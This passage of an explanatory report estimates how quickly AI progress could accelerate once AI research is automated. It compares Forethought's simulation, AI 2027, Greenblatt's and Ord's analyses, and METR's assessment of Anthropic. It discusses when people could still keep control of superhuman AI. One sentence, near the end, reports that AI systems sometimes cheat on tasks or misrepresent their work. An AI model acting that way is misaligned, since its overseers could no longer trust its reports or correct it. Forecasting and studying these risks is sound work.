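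How long a pause can last depends on competitors. In one of AI 2027's two endings, the leading American company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, but it has only a few months' lead over China. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, said in episode *50* of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026) that the team had tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months, but none seemed realistic because it required too much cooperation between governments. In the team's later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments do cooperate, and their actions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The ten-year delay is longer than nearly any difference the technical inputs make to the window.

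### A gradual build-up before ASARA

Davidson and Houlden's variant with a gradual build-up starts with today's AI instead of the sudden arrival of ASARA. At first, AI makes software progress 10% faster. The boost then grows steadily over five years to its full size, which they draw from the same range of 2 to 32.

| Progress from software alone | Sudden arrival | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|
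| 3 years in one year | 56% | 59% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 24% |

Some figures in the first column differ by a percentage point from the earlier results because Forethought reports slightly different numbers when it compares the variants.

Davidson and Houlden attribute the more dramatic explosion in this variant to two changed inputs. They raised the central value of r from 1.2 to 1.7, since the lower figure already allowed for returns getting worse in the years before ASARA. With the new range of 0.57 to 5.1, the chance that progress accelerates at the start rises from 58% to 74%. They also assumed that software could go through three more years' worth of progress before reaching its limits, for a total of 9 to 19 years, because the variant starts with less advanced software.

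Another reason is that, from the first day, the variant's equations let better software speed up research as strongly as if AI already did all of the work. People still do much of it at present, so the real feedback would be weaker. With the variant's central inputs, progress is fastest less than two years into the five-year build-up, when the direct boost from AI is only about three- or fourfold. By then software has made almost six years of progress.

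In many of these runs, most of the explosion happens before the boost reaches the size associated with ASARA. The variant's 59% and 32% are therefore better read as evidence for the possibility that much of the rapid progress comes before anyone would say AI had fully automated AI research. They can't be read as the chance of reaching a danger point within a year of full automation.

### What a millionfold gain could mean

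In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to describe six orders of magnitude of progress. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could give a company three times as many copies of its AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher in its profession. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 50th best, for example, would be a 20-fold gain in rank. For an AI that is already better than everyone, Greenblatt imagines further steps of the same size.

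| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed of thought, relative to a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research | About the tenth best person in the world | Far beyond any person |

The four billion in the table counts only numbers and speed, not the gain in ability. Greenblatt thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range, so he also measures progress in standard deviations, a statistical unit for how far someone is from the average. In a profession of two million people, the best person is roughly five standard deviations above the median. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on several exams for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Greenblatt extrapolates this to about 1.2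 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. After a millionfold increase, AI would be roughly six standard deviations beyond the best people, a bigger lead than the best person has over the median professional.

He stresses that the estimate is very rough. Exam results for two early models may provide little evidence about research far beyond human ability, and in some fields a large lead in ability might bring only a small practical advantage.

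Greenblatt thinks people might just barely keep control of AI that was four standard deviations above the human range on this scale, if they strictly limited its speed and numbers and put great effort into checking its work. His AIs start slightly below the best people, so they would reach that level after about four orders of magnitude of progress. This takes about ten months in Forethought's median run. He expects that methods like today's would probably fail for the full millionfold gain.

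Greenblatt's median estimate is six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. Forethought's median run has a little over four in its first year. Some of the difference comes from the starting point, because Greenblatt's estimate starts with AI comparable to the world's best researchers, while Forethought's run starts with ASARA, which only matches the average researcher at an AI company. Greenblatt also thinks effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year rather than tenfold, so his six orders of magnitude equal about five years of progress at that rate.

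### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate how long software would take to start improving ten times as fast as it does today. They use a simpler equation than Davidson and Houlden's, with no term for computing power and no limit on how good software can become:

Growth rate of software = constant × A^(λ − β)

λ is the return to extra research labour, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time the level of software, A, doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

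The growth rate becomes ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software takes to double training efficiency. The total time is then a geometric sum:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, software makes a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

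Chan and colleagues' estimate differs from Forethought's in two ways that partly offset each other. It has no initial jump in pace, so the first doubling takes as long after full automation as it does now. But each doubling then raises the pace by 31%, compared with about 4% at Forethought's central values. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end, while in Forethought's median run the pace jumps at once and then changes little for months.

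Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings. Under the same equation, this would take almost 18 months, more than twice as long as in Forethought's median run. The next thousandfold increase would take only about five weeks. In Forethought's median run, it takes another 19 months because returns to research have fallen by then. If Chan and colleagues' equation were right, people would have over a year to prepare but very little time to react once AI was clearly superhuman.

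Neither part of this forecast is very secure. Leaving out the initial jump in labour is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own estimate that an automated company would have the labour of at least millions of researchers. But including the jump in their equation gives an absurd result. With λ at 1.40, a 900-fold increase in labour would make progress more than 13,000 times as fast. An exponent above 1 means that each extra researcher makes the others more productive, which can't remain true for a workforce of millions. The exponent may describe how measured growth in research and software were related in the past, but it is no basis for predicting the effect of such a large and sudden change.

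The 17-month figure also depends on r staying at its historical level and on computing power and data not running short. Chan and colleagues state the first condition and say they ignore possible shortages for simplicity. Their calculation is best read as an illustration of how quickly acceleration can build up, not as a forecast of the window.

### AI 2027 and its successors

AI 2027 has a shorter timetable. Its median forecast is eight months from a superhuman coder to a "superintelligent AI researcher", which outperforms the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person outperforms the median one. It forecasts AI that is superintelligent at every cognitive task five months later.

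To compare this with their own results, Davidson and Houlden converted the milestones into years of progress. They assumed that the best researcher in the world ranks 1,000 times higher than the median one at a leading company, so twice that gap is a millionfold gain in rank. They multiplied that by 100 to cover the gap between ASARA and the best human expert. By Greenblatt's conversion, the resulting hundred-millionfold gain in rank corresponds to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of progress. They guessed that the last five months would bring another four years of progress.

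AI 2027 therefore forecasts about ten years of progress in 13 months, which is faster than about 80% of Forethought's runs. The comparison depends on several rough conversions, and the two forecasts have slightly different starting points. AI 2027 starts from a superhuman coder, which is better at programming than Forethought's ASARA but may be worse at coming up with ideas, so the 13 months probably include some time before full automation.

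The AI 2027 team has since become less confident in such a quick explosion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as the earlier model's median. The new model focuses on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Once AI can write all the code, a company is increasingly short of computing power for experiments, so choosing the right experiments matters more than writing code faster.

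The old model assumed that each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take about 70% as long as the one before. With the new model's central inputs, and better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The change comes mainly from evidence on how quickly AI moved from below-average to top human performance on past tasks, which suggested that research taste would improve more slowly than the team had assumed. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the runs.

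With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall judgement, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks these effects might make a substantial difference even within a year.

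These percentages can't be compared directly with Forethought's 57%. Lifland's period starts when AI has automated coding but not necessarily the choice of experiments, and it ends at superintelligence in nearly every cognitive task. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, that period covers closer to ten years of progress than three, so his 30% is best compared with their 18%. The AI Futures model also lets the company's computing power grow, which makes fast outcomes somewhat more likely. For this much progress, the two models' estimates are not very far apart.

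In 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model again. It now simulates the training run that a company needs before it can use a software improvement in its leading AI model, which makes very fast explosions less likely and the typical one somewhat slower. Lifland also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste after seeing early results from a new test of it, which tends to make explosions faster. Brendan, one of the forecasters, allowed for delays that a mathematical model might miss by giving each run a 25% chance of taking at least six months.

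In the revision, the project also compared AI 2027 with actual events and found that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on the measures used. This is a decent record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers only the period before full automation, so the scenario could still be wrong about how fast an intelligence explosion would go.

The project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Forethought's simulation and Greenblatt's estimate make much the same assumption, so none of them predicts how fast companies and governments will allow AI development to go.

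### A singularity within six years

In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a "singularity" within six years. Forethought's forecast is much shorter, measured in months, even though two of the four economists and researchers behind the simulation, Davidson and Houlden, also made that forecast.

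In a growth model, a singularity is a date at which the equations give an infinite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the date is still informative because the model passes every finite level of progress before that date. If software kept following the equations, it would reach any danger point in less than six years, though the six-year figure doesn't show how much less.

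The time between making three years of software progress and reaching a singularity depends on how strongly progress accelerates. With Forethought's central values and no limit on software, three years of progress would take about six months, and the singularity would come about 11 months from the start. In Chan and colleagues' equation, those times are almost 18 months and about 19 months.

Davidson and colleagues also model a larger process than Forethought's simulation does. Their model links research in several sectors, so that progress in one makes the others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. They asked when these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A six-year path to a singularity across the economy is compatible with a software explosion that takes only months, or with one that stalls while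 the slower loops continue.

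## How the length of each round limits the pace

In Forethought's simulation, software improves smoothly, and each improvement helps researchers find the next one as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a company has to design an improvement, test it, train a model with it and put that model to work before it can help with research. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If rounds are long, people could have more time than the smooth equations suggest.

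Training a new leading model is probably the slowest step. Chan and colleagues say it can take three months or more, but they know of no direct evidence on how much such steps would slow an explosion. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit companies would reach around 2027 if the trend continued.

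Smaller experiments involve waiting too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks researching neural-network designs. About 90% of that time went on training or waiting in a queue. Even if the agent had thought instantly, the project would have finished only about 10% sooner. More chips would have shortened the queue, but not necessarily the training.

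### Four rounds in a year

At the old pace of tenfold a year, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by a thousand. If each round takes three months and the next one starts immediately, four rounds fit into a year. To make three years of progress in that year, each round has to multiply effective compute by about 5.6, compared with 1.8 for three months at the old pace.

| Length of a round | Complete rounds in a year | Gain needed per round | Progress per round |
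|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8 times | 3 months' worth |
| 3 months | 4 | 5.6 times | 9 months' worth |
| 6 months | 2 | 32 times | 18 months' worth |
| 9 months | 1 | 1,000 times | 3 years' worth |

Making ten years of progress in one year would require a roughly 300-fold gain from each three-month round, which is most of the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5.

Long rounds also weaken the feedback loop. At Forethought's central values, each doubling of software makes further progress about 16% slower unless the AI workforce improves. In the smooth equations, the workforce improves continuously, which is just enough to make up for the growing difficulty. But if better AI arrives only at the end of a three-month run, the same workforce works on harder and harder problems until then, and software doubles about five times in the first three months instead of about nine.

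Davidson and Houlden don't report this case, but it can be worked out from their equations. Suppose that every improvement needs a new training run, each run uses only the software known when it began, and runs follow one another without a break. With r fixed at 1.2 and no ceiling on software, the results are as follows.

| Length of each training run | Time to discover three years' worth of improvements | Time until an AI trained with them is ready |
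|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 11 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 18 months | 21 months |

These delays are probably overestimates. Many improvements don't need a new training run, and Davidson and Houlden say their initial speed-up of 8 already accounts for training time. Still, the calculation shows that run length could matter as much as the inputs that get more attention.

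### Spending progress on shorter training

Forethought responds that a company can use some of its progress to shorten training. When researchers make training twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

Suppose that, ignoring training time, the pace of progress would double after N doublings of software. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which takes one more doubling, for a total of N + 1. Forethought's rough estimate of N is 5, so each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software progress than it would if training time were ignored. In a very aggressive scenario with N = 1, it would take twice as much.

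The estimate of 5 comes from an r of 2.5, about twice Forethought's central value. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, N starts at 20, and r falls below 1 before the pace has doubled. Under this rule, retraining makes little difference to the median run because there is little acceleration for it to delay.

To add retraining to the simulation, Davidson and Houlden change the exponent that sets each new doubling time. The original exponent is x = p(1/r − 1), and the new one is:

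x / (1 + |x|)

When progress is accelerating, x equals −1/N, and the formula changes it to −1/(N + 1). When progress is slowing, the formula gives a more gradual slowdown, because the company can lengthen its training runs again and get more capable models from the same chips. In the median case, this shortens the time needed to make six years of progress from about 26 months to about 24.

| Progress from software alone | Without retraining | With retraining |
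|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% |

None of the probabilities falls. Progress eventually slows in every simulation as software approaches its limits, and the gentler slowdown may explain the small increases. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since each simulation draws its inputs at random.

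This result depends on companies shortening their training runs as fast as progress speeds up. If software improved eight times as fast as before, a three-month run would have to shrink to 11 days to keep pace. The company would give up an eightfold gain in training efficiency, or almost a year of progress. If it had to do this after deploying ASARA, it would need nearly four years' worth of progress to produce a model three years ahead. In Forethought's median run, that takes about ten months instead of seven.

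The largest runs may also be hard to shorten by spreading the work over more chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a finding by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data can severely limit training above a threshold somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Forethought assumes that a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, the low end of that range.

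### If training runs are still long when ASARA arrives

Davidson had studied the problem in more detail a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Besides the N + 1 rule, he built a simple spreadsheet model in which a company has just spent 100 days training an AI that can automate its research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today.

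The company then uses half its training chips for research and the other half to keep training the AI with the latest methods. At first the extra training makes little difference, because it is short compared with the 100 days already completed. As the methods improve, each day of training has a larger effect, and the AI becomes better at finding new methods. In a second version of the model, the company uses all the chips for research, and every discovery improves the AI immediately.

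The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite ability, which Davidson uses as a convenient end point.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with about 20% longer under the N + 1 rule. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or other kinds of improvement were large. He thought a faster explosion was much more plausible if the first run took a month or less.

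Infinite ability is a much later end point than three years of progress, but the spreadsheet also suggests a slow start. For a 100-day first run, Davidson gives both 13-fold and 100-fold as the gain in effective compute after 200 days. Even a 100-fold gain is only two years' worth of progress, so three years' worth would take more than 200 days (about six and a half months).

Davidson attributes the gap between his two methods to their different starting points. The N + 1 rule assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI speeds up research, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet assumes that they still take about three months at that point. He considers the spreadsheet more appropriate if full automation comes suddenly, as Forethought's main simulation assumes. The small effect of retraining in that simulation is therefore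 weak evidence that long training runs wouldn't matter.

### Improvements that don't need a new model

Davidson's spreadsheet that includes retraining leaves out improvements to a model that is already trained, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and more efficient ways of running it. He thinks these improvements could allow a very fast explosion without training from scratch.

Chan and colleagues also suggest improving the same model repeatedly, but consider it unclear how far this could go. If a typical technique improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a company would need more than four techniques with non-overlapping benefits to make three years of progress. Ord points out that an AI could redesign the tools around itself within seconds. He expects the gains from such a short loop to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

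A company could also save time by continuing its research while the next model trains. Davidson's N + 1 rule treats research and training as consecutive steps, so it overstates the delay in this respect. Leading models have typically come out one to two years apart, even though training takes about three months. A company could therefore shorten its rounds considerably before training time became the main limit.

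Each round also needs training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* addresses the concern that companies now rely on data from people, such as internet text and expert demonstrations, and that once AI surpasses people, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this need for better data to slow an explosion but not stop it, because AI can already learn superhuman skills by trial and error. Trial and error works best when a computer can check the results quickly.

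### Why infinite progress needs ever-shorter rounds

If r stays above 1 and there is no ceiling, the smooth equations predict infinitely good software by a definite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this prediction depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

He writes A_n for AI's ability after n rounds and f(A) for the improvement made in a round that starts at ability A:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

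If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite by that date, however quickly the improvements grow.

For example, suppose that ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current ability. Ability is 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four rounds, and more than three million after the fifth. If ability instead grew continuously according to the same equation, it would become infinite by the end of the first round.

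If ability here means effective compute and each round takes three months, AI makes more than three years of progress in the first year. Growth is faster than exponential because each round multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last. A fixed round length rules out infinite progress in finite time, but the explosion could still be short.

Ord's theorem also covers rounds that change in length. If T_n is the length of round n, ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

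- **The rounds take a finite total time.** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- **The improvements have no finite total.** Added together, the gains from all the rounds eventually exceed any given level.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of the first condition in 1985. If AI does the work of speeding up the computers it runs on, each doubling of speed could halve the time needed for the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on would all be complete within four years. But if rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit because they shorten too slowly.

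Large improvements can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. But if the rounds shorten fast enough, each improvement can be smaller than the last, as long as the total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. He expects training time to reach a minimum, even if AI keeps making training more efficient. He thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they stopped shortening, and slow down as AI approached its limits.

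That fast exponential phase could still leave people little time. If rounds stopped shrinking at one month and each tripled effective compute, three years of progress would take about seven months. Ord himself warns that AI would be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, because a decade of progress would take a year. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

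### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited amount of research labour can be useful at any one time. A second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, unlike a second factory that produces the same goods. This would limit how much a company with millions of AI researchers could shorten each round by dividing the work among more of them.

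Forethought's equations allow for crowding, but in them each doubling of the workforce still speeds up research by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Trammell considers this implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, make and test several changes in sequence.

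He identifies two limits on the pace of AI research. Experiments contain steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without making each one faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of the second problem. One AI, the "Advisor", proposed tasks for several "Workers" that were trying to improve a program for reading XML files. In one of the three runs where the experimenters withheld the Advisor's instructions, three Workers independently added the same missing feature, and none of them improved the score. Similar duplication occurred in the other two. When Workers received instructions, they could build on each other's improvements. There were only three runs of each kind, but the results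 suggest that better coordination can raise the number of useful researchers.

Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible "parallelization technology". His model has three possible outcomes:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
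- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Even the third outcome could leave a short window, since a steady eightfold pace would produce three years of progress in nine months. The limit would matter more if it also reduced the initial speed-up. Suppose a company could make use of only about three of the 30 AIs that replace each researcher, each still thinking 30 times as fast as the researcher did. Research labour would then rise 100-fold instead of 900-fold. Under Forethought's equations, the initial speed-up would be about fourfold, and three years of progress would take almost 15 months.

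Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. That could produce a large one-time gain when AI takes over the research. But copies of today's AI tend to produce similar ideas, which limits the value of adding more, though he expects developers to make them more diverse eventually. AI could also speed up research by getting smarter, without a larger workforce.

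Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size the agents start mostly duplicating each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

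## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Forethought's simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, which no company has yet achieved. But if the feedback in the model is real, a weaker form of it should appear earlier, as AI takes over part of the work and speeds up research. Data from AI companies now give some idea of whether this is happening.

### How much a better model has to help

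In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether better AI could keep progress accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. The test can be used before AI research is fully automated. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

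The condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

Return to research × research effort gained per point × points gained from better software > 1

The return to research, like the historical estimates of r, compares two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They estimate how many points better software adds by comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Tenfold more computing power adds about 15 points, or 6.5 per unit of natural logarithm, and they assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds just as many. The research effort gained per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

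Their estimate of the actual gain is rougher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

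The true figure is probably lower than 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people struggle to judge their own speed-up. The 9% is also based on engineers' productivity alone, which is only part of research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which lowers the figure to about 4% per point.

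The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 7% if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research could be lower and the threshold higher.

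Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be a temporary "growth spurt", because AI may mostly improve parts of the software that have little room left to improve. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

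Better data would narrow these ranges. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes on running AI. If researchers knew that share, they could make another estimate of the gain per point by multiplying it by 0.15 to 0.3, a factor that compares the value of a more capable model with the value of more copies. Even with a factor of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024 and to run trials of how much a more capable model speeds up research. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

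### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR has come closest to measuring the acceleration directly. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

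The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

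METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found nothing clearly about to hold progress back (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

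Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

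The public data also fit another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings by noting that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited AI with that speed-up, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, with Anthropic a year behind. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

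Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that it fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. New tests may not settle this soon. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

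### From faster coding to faster progress

A company can speed up one task enormously but its research much less. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to infer how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Growth in computing power has not sped up, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or about four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the required increase in labour to about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have reported informally.

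| What speeds up at Anthropic | Approximate speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's own count |
| Staff productivity, April 2026 | 4 times | Staff survey |
| Staff productivity, November 2026 | 12 times | Informal staff reports |
| Research labour | 10 times | Cotra's calculation |
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times | Cotra's calculation |
| Overall progress | 2 times | METR's assessment |

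The amount of code written is the hardest of these measurements to interpret. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and the other half is essential work that AI can't speed up. Even instant coding would then only double the engineer's output. Readers discussed this limit under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. An eightfold increase in code means either that AI also helps with the other half or that engineers now produce code they once wouldn't have bothered to write. Such code may lead to few discoveries. One reader in the same discussion said they could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

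Chan and colleagues reported that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, researchers would be only about 35% more productive. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from work that people still supervise closely. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

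Tests of AI's research skills give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. They cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in which AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note, so people still have to step in.

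AI is getting better at deciding what to try next. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

This matters for a software explosion because better choices let a company learn more from a fixed supply of chips. In Forethought's equations, getting twice as much from every experiment would speed up software progress by about 23%. But the 64% figure doesn't measure how much more a company learns from each experiment when AI makes the choices.

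### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

AI could double the pace of research without causing any further acceleration. To judge whether the gains compound, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

METR's findings changed Davidson's mind most about the supply of labour, which grew much faster than he had expected from a moderate improvement in the models. He also thinks they rule out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which computing power sets the pace however much labour grows. But bottlenecks could still appear as labour grows further, and some improvements may only be possible with larger training runs. Davidson now thinks an explosion is more likely, but says it could still go either way.

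Cunningham and colleagues' test can also be applied to the newer figures. The recent trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's, that equals almost two tenfold increases in effective compute, or two years of progress by Forethought's count. If Cotra is right about the tenfold gain in labour, and all of it came in that one year, each point would have made labour about 8% more productive. Research effort as a whole would have grown by only about 4% per point, well below the 15% needed.

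The result depends on when the gain came. If almost all of it came in the last six months, research effort grew by about 8% per point, which would pass the test only at the lower threshold of 7%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think each additional point must recently have been adding more than the one before. The feedback therefore appears to exist and to be getting stronger, but public evidence doesn't show that it can yet sustain acceleration without more chips and staff.

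### When the window would begin

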